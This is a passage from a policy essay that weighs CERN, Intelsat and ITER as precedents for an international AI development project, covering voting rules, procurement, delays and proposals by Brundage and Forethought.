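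CERN did catch up. The amended convention of 1971 provided for a much larger accelerator, which physicists later converted to collide protons with antiprotons. In 1983 they used it to discover the W and Z particles, which carry the force behind some kinds of radioactive decay. The United States responded with plans for the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring in Texas that would have reached about three times the energy of any accelerator CERN has built. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after its estimated cost had more than doubled and contractors had dug part of the tunnel. CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) the following year, and physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012.

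Joint funding probably helped CERN outlast its American competitor, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which depended on one legislature that voted on its budget every year. A CERN member must give at least a year's notice before leaving, and the others can carry on without it. But CERN was also lucky. It could put the LHC in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier machine, and if Congress had kept funding the Texas collider, Americans might well have found the Higgs boson first.

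CERN's joint projects have been slow. The LHC took fourteen years from approval to its first beam in 2008, and Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers contributed to it. The Council is now preparing a successor 90 kilometres around, which Swissinfo's *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries* puts in the 2040s. To Vima's *How AI is revolutionizing the search for universe's secrets* reports critics' complaints that there have been few dramatic discoveries since 2012. It is hard to blame the voting rules for most of this delay. CERN kept pace with its rivals partly because colliders take a long time to build under any government, and the American one would also have needed a decade or more.

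### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a CERN for AI at a 2017 summit in Geneva, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Others have since used the name for quite different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts the overlapping and competing descriptions into five concepts, and finds no consistent opinion on the form or even the purpose of such a body.

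Chatham House examines a proposal for what is mainly a safety laboratory, much like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described. It could compare models from several labs, which no single company can easily do. It could also produce things that companies have little commercial reason to supply, such as auditing tools and public tests of how reliable a model is. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* likewise concludes that an international body is better placed to study AI risks than national or local ones.

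Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has something much bigger in mind. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes that a growing coalition of companies and countries merge their efforts into one civilian project, which would in time become the leading developer of advanced AI. Its members would proceed roughly in this order:

1. They design and build chips and data centres that are very hard to steal from or tamper with.
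2. They work together on safety research and agree on a plan for going beyond human-level intelligence.
3. They carry out the plan.
4. They distribute smaller versions of the resulting models around the world.

Security comes first because thieves would otherwise take whatever the project developed. Brundage's main practical argument is that competition leaves companies no time to be careful. Several have models of similar strength, so one that stops to fix a safety problem risks falling behind. A project with a long lead could stop without falling behind. He also points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher may work for different companies, and perhaps not for the one whose models most need them.

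The argument is sound, but it assumes that the project would lead the field. The project would be at the frontier from its first day if the top companies joined at the start, but if they stayed out, it would spend its early years constructing secure buildings while they trained better models. Brundage seems well aware of this. He says that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", and that the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that would suit the interests of companies and governments.

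### Five forces

RAND proposes using Porter's five forces, a tool from business strategy, to judge which of its own concepts would be worth the effort. Companies use the tool to work out how hard it would be to prosper in an industry. The five forces are existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes for the product, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.

None of these puts much pressure on CERN. Its rivals are other public laboratories, which share their discoveries. Few newcomers can afford a large collider, and a physicist who needs one has no substitute. CERN's suppliers have few other customers for accelerator magnets. Its users mostly work at universities and could not switch to a cheaper collider.

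A public builder of frontier AI would face all five. Its rivals would be the labs, and open-weight models would be a substitute that is free to download. Its users could easily switch to a commercial product. New competitors could enter more easily than in physics, since anyone with enough money can rent a data centre. Suppliers might be the worst problem. Brundage observes that individual companies have little leverage over chipmakers such as Nvidia when everyone is desperate for chips, which is one reason he wants governments to push jointly for more secure ones. A coalition of states would have more bargaining power than one company but would still have to bid against the labs. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, which proposes a European version, budgets €30–35 billion over three years for competitive computing infrastructure.

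A safety laboratory would avoid most of this competition because companies sell little of what it would produce. But it would depend heavily on the frontier labs, since only they could give it their newest models. Chatham House warns that without a legal duty to share information, the labs would keep much of it to themselves, and outside researchers would learn of problems late. Sharing also carries a security risk, because some tests may require a copy of the model, and each copy could be stolen. A joint laboratory could sensibly start with research into how models work internally, which might not require the latest ones.

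### Where the comparison breaks down

CERN has never had to compete with a company, because there is no commercial market for discoveries in particle physics. Its founders could recruit young engineers who gave up secure jobs at home with only a "moral commitment" that the laboratory would exist, and Brookhaven's physicists helped the project. An AI company, by contrast, has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret and to outbid a public laboratory for staff. Chatham House suggests that some researchers would find public work less attractive if it meant working behind the frontier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites both Airbus and CERN as precedents for joint AI development. Airbus may be the better comparison for an institution that builds AI systems, since European governments backed it to compete with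 established American aircraft manufacturers.

The lack of a market also limits what we can learn from CERN about capture by special interests, because no industry has ever had much to gain from steering its research. Chatham House argues that CERN's broad membership and one vote per state protect it from such interests. This may be right, but nobody knows how well the protection would hold against companies with much to gain.

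Open publication is harder to carry over. It made CERN easier to agree on, because members had no secrets to divide. For tests and safety methods it would work just as well in AI. For a frontier model it would mean letting anyone copy the thing that Brundage wants the tightest possible security to protect. He suggests that the project might even have to keep some staff from knowing what others have discovered, so that one leak could not give away everything, and he would have an agency such as the US National Security Agency attack its defences regularly. A laboratory like that could be worth having, but it would have lost the openness that made CERN acceptable to its members. (Brundage himself is unsure whether to keep using the name.)

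Equipment also becomes outdated faster in AI than in particle physics. The Proton Synchrotron, built in 1959, is still part of the accelerator chain that feeds the LHC, whereas AI processors are usually outdated within a few years. CERN took a little over six years from the signing of its convention to complete its first large machine. OpenAI released GPT-3 about six years ago, and a laboratory that had spent those years building a computer to train it would be useless at the frontier today.

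That comparison is somewhat unfair. Data centres consist of many identical processors, so, as Chatham House points out, a new institute could expand much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects. It could also rent computing time while it built its own data centres, much as CERN's theorists worked in Copenhagen until Geneva had buildings for them. Sustaining the spending would be harder. CERN's members could approve a machine and use it for decades, but an AI laboratory would have to persuade its members to buy a new one every few years, probably at a higher price each time.

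At CERN, experts had a plan before governments formally met, and construction began before the treaty was in force. This does not fit the view in *A CERN for AI is a distraction* that political agreement has to come before technical work. The essay cites the ozone treaties, in which governments signed a general convention and then tightened the controls with expert advice. The two cases probably differ because CERN restrained nobody. A group of willing states could set up an AI laboratory as CERN was set up, starting with a small provisional body, but Brundage's project would need the consent of the companies it would merge, which early planning cannot replace.

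### CERN's agreement with Mistral

On 15 October 2026, CERN and Mistral, a French AI company that develops open-weight models, signed a statement of intent to build what they call a Large Physics Model. Reuters journalist Leo Marchandon gives its name as Flare. Engineers will train it on billions of simulated proton collisions, rather than the text used to train chatbots. At present, a series of specialised programs turns detector signals into a list of the particles each collision produced. Flare should take over the work of several of these programs, flag unusual events and help evaluate designs for future detectors.

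The idea was already under discussion at CERN in May 2025, when the laboratory hosted a talk, *Large Physics Models and EuCAIF* (2025), about models for physics that the scientific community would own and develop itself. That September, Sebastian Wuchterl (2025), in *Large Physics Model*, presented a project to train one on data from CMS, one of the LHC's big detectors. CERN had the physicists, about an exabyte (a million terabytes) of stored LHC data and long experience with large-scale computing. Mistral contributes expertise in training large models. So even a public laboratory that leads the world in its own field saw an advantage in getting that expertise from a company.

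But the agreement is poor evidence on whether a public body could build frontier AI. Flare is a specialised tool, and according to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, particle physicists' models have needed only a small fraction of the computing power routinely available to their field. CERN and Mistral have also committed themselves to little so far. They disclosed no budget or timetable. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said that the whole physics community should be able to share the results, but the announcement left open who would own the model.

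## Intelsat: speed bought by giving one member control

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a commercial enterprise from the start, unlike CERN, which has never had to sell anything. Its members owned the satellites jointly and charged for the telephone calls and television broadcasts that passed through them. Governments founded it in August 1964, its first satellite was in orbit the following April, and by July 1969 it covered nearly the whole globe. Throughout those years one American company, Comsat, held a majority of the votes and ran the system.

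### Why the United States did not leave satellites to AT&T

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, asked the federal regulator for permission to launch an experimental communications satellite. The request surprised the government, which had no policy on the matter, according to *Communications Satellites*, Whalen's history for NASA. AT&T wanted medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a network needs dozens of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Geosynchronous satellites orbit much higher and stay above the same point on the equator, and three can cover most of the world.

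*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by the research group Forethought, explains why the US government disliked AT&T's plan. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and hoped to win over developing countries by connecting them. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve those countries, because most traffic ran between America and Europe. The armed forces also preferred geosynchronous satellites, whose ground stations could be simple and portable.

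In 1962 Congress therefore authorised Comsat, a private company mandated to build a global system with other countries. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, public shareholders elected six, and telephone and telegraph carriers the other six. The carriers bought half the shares, and AT&T alone had about 29%. Even so, Comsat turned down a joint offer from AT&T and RCA and ordered geosynchronous satellites from Hughes Aircraft for its first two systems.

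### Eight months from treaty to launch

Intelsat's founding treaty had only fifteen articles, and the participating telephone administrations and companies signed a second agreement of similar length. The treaty took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, because it needed unconditional signatures from only two governments. CERN's founders, by comparison, had waited fifteen months for ratifications. The other governments could apply the Intelsat treaty provisionally while their parliaments considered it, and several did not approve it until the first satellite was in orbit.

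Forethought attributes the quick negotiations partly to American impatience and partly to the small number of parties. Washington kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. The parties also called the arrangements "interim" and put off the hardest questions. Members were to receive a report by January 1969 on what should replace these arrangements.

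Hughes's satellite, Early Bird, went up on 6 April 1965. According to ESA's *28 June*, commercial service began on 28 June, and the satellite could carry 240 telephone circuits or one television channel. Whalen puts its capacity at almost ten times that of the undersea telephone cables, at nearly a tenth of the price.

The eight months between treaty and launch make Intelsat look faster than it was. Comsat had ordered the satellite on 16 April 1964, four months before the treaty (COMSAT 1978). NASA had already flown experimental satellites from Hughes, and Europe, Brazil and Japan had ground stations from earlier trials. The new members reimbursed Comsat for their share of its past spending, with interest, and accepted the contracts it had already signed. Counted from Kennedy's public commitment in May 1961, the first satellite took almost four years and global coverage took eight. Intelsat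 missed the treaty's target of basic global coverage in late 1967 by more than a year.

Still, this was fast for an international organisation, mainly because Intelsat did not have to build up a staff before it could start. Comsat already had engineers, a supplier and money. Its share issue that June had raised about $196 million, almost enough to cover the whole interim system, whose cost the treaty put at $200 million.

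### A vote worked through

Each member paid a fixed percentage of the costs, called its quota, owned the same percentage of the satellites and had the same percentage of the votes. The founders based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. This favoured the United States, all the more because long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam also counted. In Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the annex lists nineteen prospective members. Comsat has 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. Altogether the Europeans have 30.5%. (Forethought gives Comsat 60.1%, apparently by transposing two digits.)

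A committee representing the larger members and groups of smaller ones was supposed to seek unanimity. If it could not agree, an ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, which Comsat had alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more, including those on the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the price of using the system. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, so with Comsat holding 61.0 points, they had to reach at least 73.5.

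If the committee had not agreed after sixty days on which satellites would provide global coverage, the treaty lowered the required margin for that decision to 8.5 points.

| In favour | Votes | First 60 days (73.5 needed) | Afterwards (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Comsat, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
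| Everyone except Comsat | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

Comsat could thus block any of the fourteen kinds of decision but could not pass one alone. Europe, voting as a bloc, could delay the choice of satellite for sixty days. After that, Comsat needed only 8.5 more points, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The United States had insisted on including these three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The sixty-day rule also applied to budgets, contracts and launches for the first phases of the system. It did not apply to prices or to amendments of the second agreement, so a united Europe could block those permanently.

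New members could not end Comsat's majority. Existing members' quotas shrank as others joined, but the treaty limited newcomers to 17% in total, so Comsat's share could fall from 61.0% to no less than 83% of that, or about 50.6%.

In practice, the committee took most decisions unanimously. This may mean the members generally agreed, or that members who expected to lose saw no point in forcing a vote. The quotas also understate Comsat's influence, because the treaty made it the manager of the system. Comsat drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to buy, chose the contractors and signed the contracts. The committee had to approve any contract above $500,000, but it was usually considering proposals Comsat had prepared.

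### The price of control

European members came to resent that a company answering to American shareholders and an American regulator was both the majority owner of an international system and its paid manager. The arrangement was close to capture by a leading state, except that the other members had knowingly agreed to it.

They also complained about contracts. The treaty required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread orders among member countries only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. That kept the system cheap and modern, but American manufacturers were well ahead, so Hughes built the first two generations of satellites and TRW, another American company, built the third. Members could use inventions from the contracts royalty-free, but only for Intelsat equipment, which was of limited help to a European company that wanted to build satellites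 for other customers.

Both sides had expected these disputes. The Europeans had accepted the interim terms partly because they thought the American lead would shrink and strengthen their bargaining position. Washington had agreed to renegotiate because it cared most about the early choices, above all the type of satellite. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* (1967), a collection of material for the talks, includes separate American papers on procurement and on inventions and data. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), from the first conference in early 1969, discusses whether Intelsat should become a legal entity that could make its own contracts instead of relying on Comsat, which had until then acted as the members' agent.

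The interim treaty had called for permanent arrangements by January 1970, but the members did not agree on a text until May 1971, after a compromise proposal from Japan and Australia. The new agreement took effect in February 1973. The interim treaty had no expiry date, so Comsat kept its majority while the talks continued. The new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and transferred management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. It gave every country one vote in a new assembly but left daily business to a board that still weighted votes by share. It also created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim terms had ruled out.

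Intelsat kept up technically after Comsat lost control. Comsat, which had reason to praise Intelsat, reported in 1978 that the newest satellites carried 6,000 calls and that those of the 1980s would carry at least 12,000. But Intelsat gradually lost its near-monopoly. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and American companies soon followed. Regional systems appeared in the 1980s, and a private company, Pan American Satellite, began to compete internationally in 1986. In 1988, the first optical-fibre cable across the Atlantic ended the satellites' large price advantage.

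Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices for service between rich countries. Its rules required it to charge every country the same prices, so it had to make the same cuts in poorer countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The Cold War was over, so the United States had less interest in using satellite service to win those countries over. Rich members withdrew their support, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company. By then it had done most of what its founders wanted, and other firms could provide much of the service without a treaty.

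### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's constitution to advanced AI. Five of its nine proposed founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would not be a founder, to leave room for China, but could join later.

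| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries that follow the project's rules, members or not | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The project would hire one or more labs to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Half of its data centres would be in the United States. The leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch to shut down the data centres. Engineers would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that using it would require the consent of two thirds of them. These precautions are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it succeeds. The author concedes that Washington might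 reject the switches, and suggests letting each founder own some of the processors and destroy its own if others break the agreement.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have. Major ones, such as which lab to hire, what values to give the model and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. If all shares counted, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points to reach two thirds of the votes, and the other founders together have exactly 15. But companies would get no votes for their shares. If they bought the entire 23% and the count left those shares out, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could reach two thirds alone. The allies would then depend on the founders' consent rule for protection, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that rule.

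Forethought wants a monopoly for much the same reason as Brundage, so that the developer is free to slow down at dangerous moments. It wants several governments in charge because a single country that controlled superintelligence might become a dictatorship over the rest of the world. The proposed coalition could have more money and legitimacy than a purely American project, and it would be easier to set up than a UN project and less exposed to a Security Council veto.

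The author doubts some of this himself. More bureaucracy could let competitors overtake the project, or lead to incompetent decisions about a dangerous technology. Well-regulated companies might innovate more, and would not put so much power in one place. In a footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

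The draft treaty's interim status, borrowed from Intelsat, seems especially risky. The treaty is to be replaced within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964 the smaller members were willing to wait because they expected the American lead to shrink. If advanced AI speeds up its own development, the leader's advantage could instead grow during the interim period, and the promise to renegotiate might mean little by then.

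### Whether the United States would join

In 1964 nobody was selling a regular satellite service. AT&T had done research and wanted to offer one, but it depended on the government to launch its satellites. The government could create Comsat without closing an existing business, and AT&T got a large shareholding in it. AI developers, by contrast, already have customers, models and most of the processors. Under Forethought's plan, any leading lab that did not win the contract would have to stop frontier training or ask the project for permission. The winners would presumably like the plan, but the other labs would have strong reasons to fight it in Congress and plenty of money to do so.

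The allies have more to offer now than they had in 1964. The United States depends on ASML, a Dutch company, for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Allies could promise a secure supply, share the cost and encourage their researchers to take part. They could also threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China, although Forethought admits that such threats are far outside what governments would consider today. Stronger allies might also slow the negotiations by holding out for better terms.

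Washington needs a partnership less if it can control AI alone, as it did when it cut off foreign access to Mythos. With a 52% share, it would give up little control over ordinary decisions, but it would have to accept limits on the most important ones. Forethought thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders come to expect AI to improve itself explosively, though it thinks they probably won't. Even if they did, they might prefer to keep such a powerful technology to themselves.

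Washington backed Intelsat in the 1960s because it wanted a system that reached poor countries as well as rich ones, which AT&T was unlikely to provide. The closest equivalent in AI may be a coordinated slowdown, which competing labs are unlikely to arrange by themselves. American leaders who wanted a slowdown would have a reason to consider a joint project, but they could also try to regulate the companies at home and negotiate limits with China.

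*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* offers a way around the companies' resistance. It would leave development with one or more corporations, encourage people around the world to buy shares in them, and rely on government regulation and stronger corporate governance. The paper argues that this is more practical than an Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. That argument is persuasive about the companies, but the proposal would do less for a foreign government worried about access, because owning shares in Anthropic would not have kept Mythos available.

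## ITER and the private fusion companies

The governments behind ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, divided the manufacturing among themselves, whereas Intelsat bought the best satellites available, which at first came from American companies. The governments originally expected to switch the reactor on in 2016 and now expect to do so in 2034. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a private company in Massachusetts, plans to start a smaller machine called SPARC in 2027.

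Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. ITER and SPARC are tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers in which magnets keep an extremely hot gas, or plasma, away from the walls. Their main fuel will be a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Physicists judge such machines by a ratio called Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power put into the plasma. ITER's goal is a Q of at least 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion from 50 megawatts of heating. Q leaves out the electricity that the magnets, pumps and cooling plant use, so a machine can have a Q above 1 and still consume more power than it produces.

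### Twenty-one years to an agreement

ITER began at the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted joint projects to ease the tension of the arms race. Fusion was suitable because both sides had roughly equal knowledge of it, according to *Fusion Energy* (2014), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and several European countries agreed to design a reactor together.

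The United States left ITER in 1999, after members of Congress objected that the machine was too large, too expensive and technically unsound. The remaining partners shrank the design and cut the estimated cost to about $5 billion. President Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would return. China and South Korea joined the same year, and India joined in December 2005. In November 2006, six countries and the European Union signed the ITER Agreement.

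As host, the EU pays almost half the construction cost, and the other six members each pay about 9%. Any member except the EU may leave after ten years, but it still owes its full share of the construction cost. This makes ITER much harder to cancel than the Texas collider was.

### Four schedules

| Schedule | First operation | Deuterium–tritium operation | Cost estimates of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
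| 2006 | 2016 | – | About $5 billion |
| As it stood in early 2014 | 2020 | 2027 | At least €16 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | About €20 billion by 2024 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | A further €5 billion |

There was also a target of 2018 between the first two schedules, according to a news report reposted on the blog The Dragon's Tales (2014).

ITER's latest delay is less severe than the move from 2025 to 2034 suggests. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the "first plasma" planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, with four more stages of assembly to follow. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, called it "rather symbolic". Under the new plan, engineers will install more of the machine before beginning 27 months of research. Operation at full magnetic energy has slipped by three years, to 2036, and operation with deuterium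 and tritium has slipped by four years. Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025) sets a target of 2044 for the main goal, a Q of 10, 38 years after the agreement.

Nobody seems able to say what ITER will cost in total. Members make most of their contributions as finished components, and each pays its own manufacturers in its own currency. The project keeps its accounts in a virtual currency, "ITER units of account". When Barabaschi announced the extra €5 billion in 2024, he declined to give a new total because this arrangement is so complex, according to Physics World. The members have not agreed to pay for the whole schedule. By late 2025 the ITER Council, which represents their governments, had approved costs only through 2028, subject to those governments' confirmation.

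In 2005 the US Department of Energy expected to spend $1.1 billion on the American share of ITER and finish it in 2013. By 2013 it estimated that the work would cost $3.9 billion and finish in 2033, and its internal reviewers thought $4 billion to $6.5 billion more likely.

### How contributions in kind slow the work

Each member must deliver an assigned set of components, along with some cash and staff. The usual explanation is that every government wanted its own industry to learn the technologies a fusion power plant would need, and the division of labour fits this. Six of the seven members produced superconducting strand for the main magnets, from nine suppliers. Europe made ten of the large D-shaped coils and Japan made nine. For the divertor, which removes heat and exhaust from the plasma, Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner targets and the frames, and Russia the domes.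 A Chinese consortium will assemble these parts before they go to France.

A central body, the ITER Organization, specifies the parts and assembles the reactor, but each member has its own "domestic agency", and these agencies buy most of the parts from manufacturers. CERN, by contrast, has a cash budget and a single management.

If a manufacturer cannot make a part as designed, it has to ask its domestic agency for a change, and the agency takes the request to the ITER Organization. Engineers there must work out how the change would affect neighbouring parts, which other agencies may have ordered in other countries. Those agencies may then have to renegotiate their contracts, and they will want somebody else to pay. The ITER Organization cannot order the work itself, because the agencies hold the contracts. If the agencies do not settle the matter, it goes to the Council, where officials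 from seven governments have to agree. Meanwhile, the factories may be waiting or making parts that no longer fit.

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, is a good example. Europe was to make seven of its nine sectors and South Korea the other two. *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* describes how the two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances and duplicated each other's tests, although the ITER Organization would have to weld all the sectors together. Any modification affected other components, and the resulting "almost endless to-and-fro" had already cost tens of millions of euros. In 2016 the Korean manufacturer took over two of the European sectors, and by 2024 it had delivered all four of its sectors, according to its parent company, HD Hyundai (2026). The last European sector reached the site on 2 October 2026, after 16 years of European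 manufacturing, according to OKdiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026).

Contributions in kind do have a political advantage. Governments can spend most of the money at home, which makes the spending easier to defend to voters. The seven members probably would not all have joined on other terms. The arrangement has also survived considerable hostility between members. In 2025, Russia was still supplying parts to the project, which the EU hosts and the United States helps fund.

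A joint AI laboratory might also accept contributions in kind, most likely as computing time, which European countries already pool. This should cause less trouble than at ITER, because an hour on one processor can usually replace an hour on another, while no other part can replace a missing piece of ITER's vessel. The same trouble would arise if every member insisted on designing part of the model or hosting part of the main data centre to give its own industry experience.

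### The assessment of 2013

The ITER Agreement requires an outside review of the project's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, led the third review with two other Americans (Fusion Power Associates, *ITER Council Focuses on Management*, 2014). They submitted it in October 2013, and the *New Yorker* published a leaked summary. The reviewers wrote, "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control."

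The problems Madia's team found closely match the project's structure. Staff at the ITER Organization did not think their success depended on the domestic agencies. Senior managers had refused to change the official schedule even when staff worked out more realistic ones, and staff could not challenge it openly. The Council avoided or delayed difficult decisions because it relied on consensus. The team urged Council members to behave like a board of directors and to make decisions even when they disagreed.

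The Council's habit of seeking consensus held up decisions that its rules allowed it to put to a vote. GAO found that the Department of Energy had circulated papers suggesting reforms but never submitted them as formal proposals, on which the Council could have voted. American officials said that earlier chairs had put off discussing such issues and had run meetings mainly to reach consensus.

Nationality also affected appointments. Japan received the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the site to Europe, and the partners later let it name the second, Osamu Motojima. He complained that he could not always appoint the best-qualified people to key posts regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, the American who chaired the Council from 2014, replied that Motojima had the power to do so but did not always resist political pressure, as Physics Today's *Turmoil at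 ITER continues* (2014) reports.

The response was slow. Reviewers recommended many management improvements in 2009, about six years before the Council endorsed an action plan. An Indian team raised many of the same problems in 2011. After Madia's report, the Council met in an extraordinary session in February 2014 and unanimously approved reforms on every point. It appointed a new director-general and endorsed the action plan only in March 2015, according to the *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* by Fusion for Energy, ITER's European domestic agency. The new schedule followed in 2016.

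### Delays that any builder might have had

Some of ITER's problems came from building things for the first time. Before ITER, manufacturers worldwide made about 15 tonnes a year of niobium-tin strand, the superconductor in ITER's strongest magnets. The project needed several hundred tonnes, and suppliers eventually raised output to 100 tonnes a year. Producing all the magnets took about 17 years. A private company that wanted the same magnets would have faced the same shortage, though it might have ordered from fewer suppliers.

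Assembly crews also had to learn by doing. They combine each vessel sector with two magnet coils and a cooled thermal shield that protects the magnets from heat, and then a crane lowers the whole module into the reactor pit. Assembling a module took 18 months in 2021, but one module took six and a half months in 2025.

The faulty components are harder to classify. In late 2021 engineers found leaks in the thermal shield caused by cracks in its cooling pipes. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) attributes the cracks to stress from bending and welding combined with chlorine left by silver plating. Workers had to lift an installed module back out of the pit. The edges of several vessel sectors were also the wrong shape for welding, and repairing them took three years. Both problems were failures of quality control more than of fusion science, and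 a single company could have made the same mistakes. The scattered contracts may have made the faults harder to catch early, but the known causes do not prove that they did.

The repairs cannot explain why ITER missed its 2025 date, because its managers had acknowledged in October 2020, a year before the leaks, that the date was out of reach. They later blamed the pandemic, the difficulty of novel components, poor quality and over-optimistic planning. The cost of the American share also rose for several reasons. According to GAO, a better understanding of hardware costs added about $770 million between 2008 and 2013, while delays added about $544 million. Some of those delays came from the international schedule and some from limited American funding.

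Barabaschi accepts part of the political explanation, writing that organisational complexity and political constraints, including the partnership itself, contributed substantially to the overruns. He took charge only in 2022, so the admission is less damaging to him than it would have been to his predecessors, but it is consistent with what Madia's team found.

Work has gone better since. Crews lowered the sixth of nine modules into the pit on 28 July 2026, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to 24 Kanal's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. The seventh is due in early December and the last in mid-2027. ITER still has the same seven members and the same contributions in kind, so better management can evidently make up for some of the structure's weaknesses. But ITER drew up this schedule in 2024, after abandoning the previous one,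 and much of the machine's interior is unfinished.

### Commonwealth Fusion Systems and SPARC

A group from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded CFS in 2018. Its main advantage is its magnets, which it winds from high-temperature superconducting tape that can work in stronger magnetic fields. ITER's large coils reach about 12 tesla, while CFS and MIT tested a large coil at 20 tesla in 2021. Other things being equal, the fusion power from a given volume of plasma rises with roughly the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field multiplies the power by about sixteen. Stronger magnets therefore allow a much smaller tokamak, which is quicker to build.

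CFS raised $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in July 2026. POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* puts the company's total at $4 billion, which CFS estimates is about 30% of all the capital that fusion companies have raised.

| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Agreement signed in 2006 | Company founded in 2018 |
| Who pays | Seven members, mostly in kind | Investors |
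| First target for operation | 2016 | 2025 |
| Current target | 2034 | 2027 |
| Energy goal | Q of at least 10, by 2044 | Q above 1, date not fixed |
| State in 2026 | Six of nine vessel modules in the pit | About 80% complete, by the company's estimate |

SPARC is late too, though by two years rather than eighteen. Even the 2027 date looks tight. CFS's marketing chief said in January 2026 that the machine was roughly 70% complete and would start in 2027, according to Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). In late July the chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, put it at about 80% and had no update on the completion date. At that rate, the rest would take about another year, which would leave only a few months of 2027 for testing. (The percentages are round numbers, and the last parts of a machine may go faster or slower than the first.)

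CFS has shown that it can make very strong magnets and raise a lot of money, but it has not yet produced fusion in SPARC. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article on the company's blog, presents a Q above 1 as a forecast. ARC, CFS's planned 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, is further away. Mumgaard promises commercial fusion on the grid in the 2030s. Google has agreed to buy half of ARC's output, which shows a rich customer's confidence but is not evidence that the plant will work.

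Other companies are at a similar or earlier stage. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026), the American firm Helion became the first private company to report measurable deuterium–tritium fusion and a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees in February 2026. Measurable fusion is still far short of net energy.

Barabaschi doubts that commercial fusion is only a few years away. He says the walls of a compact tokamak are harder to protect because the intense heat is spread over a smaller surface. A power plant would also have to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a layer of lithium, and he says nobody has a design for this layer that produces enough tritium, fits into a machine of ITER's size and survives there. He runs the companies' largest rival, so he is hardly neutral, but these are real obstacles. ITER is supposed to test tritium production,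 but SPARC is not designed to solve that problem.

SPARC could still reach a Q above 1 long before ITER. Even if it started five years late, in 2032, it would be running two years before ITER's first research and seven years before ITER uses tritium. If it succeeded, the company would be the first to reach net energy in a tokamak, but it would not yet have built a working power plant.

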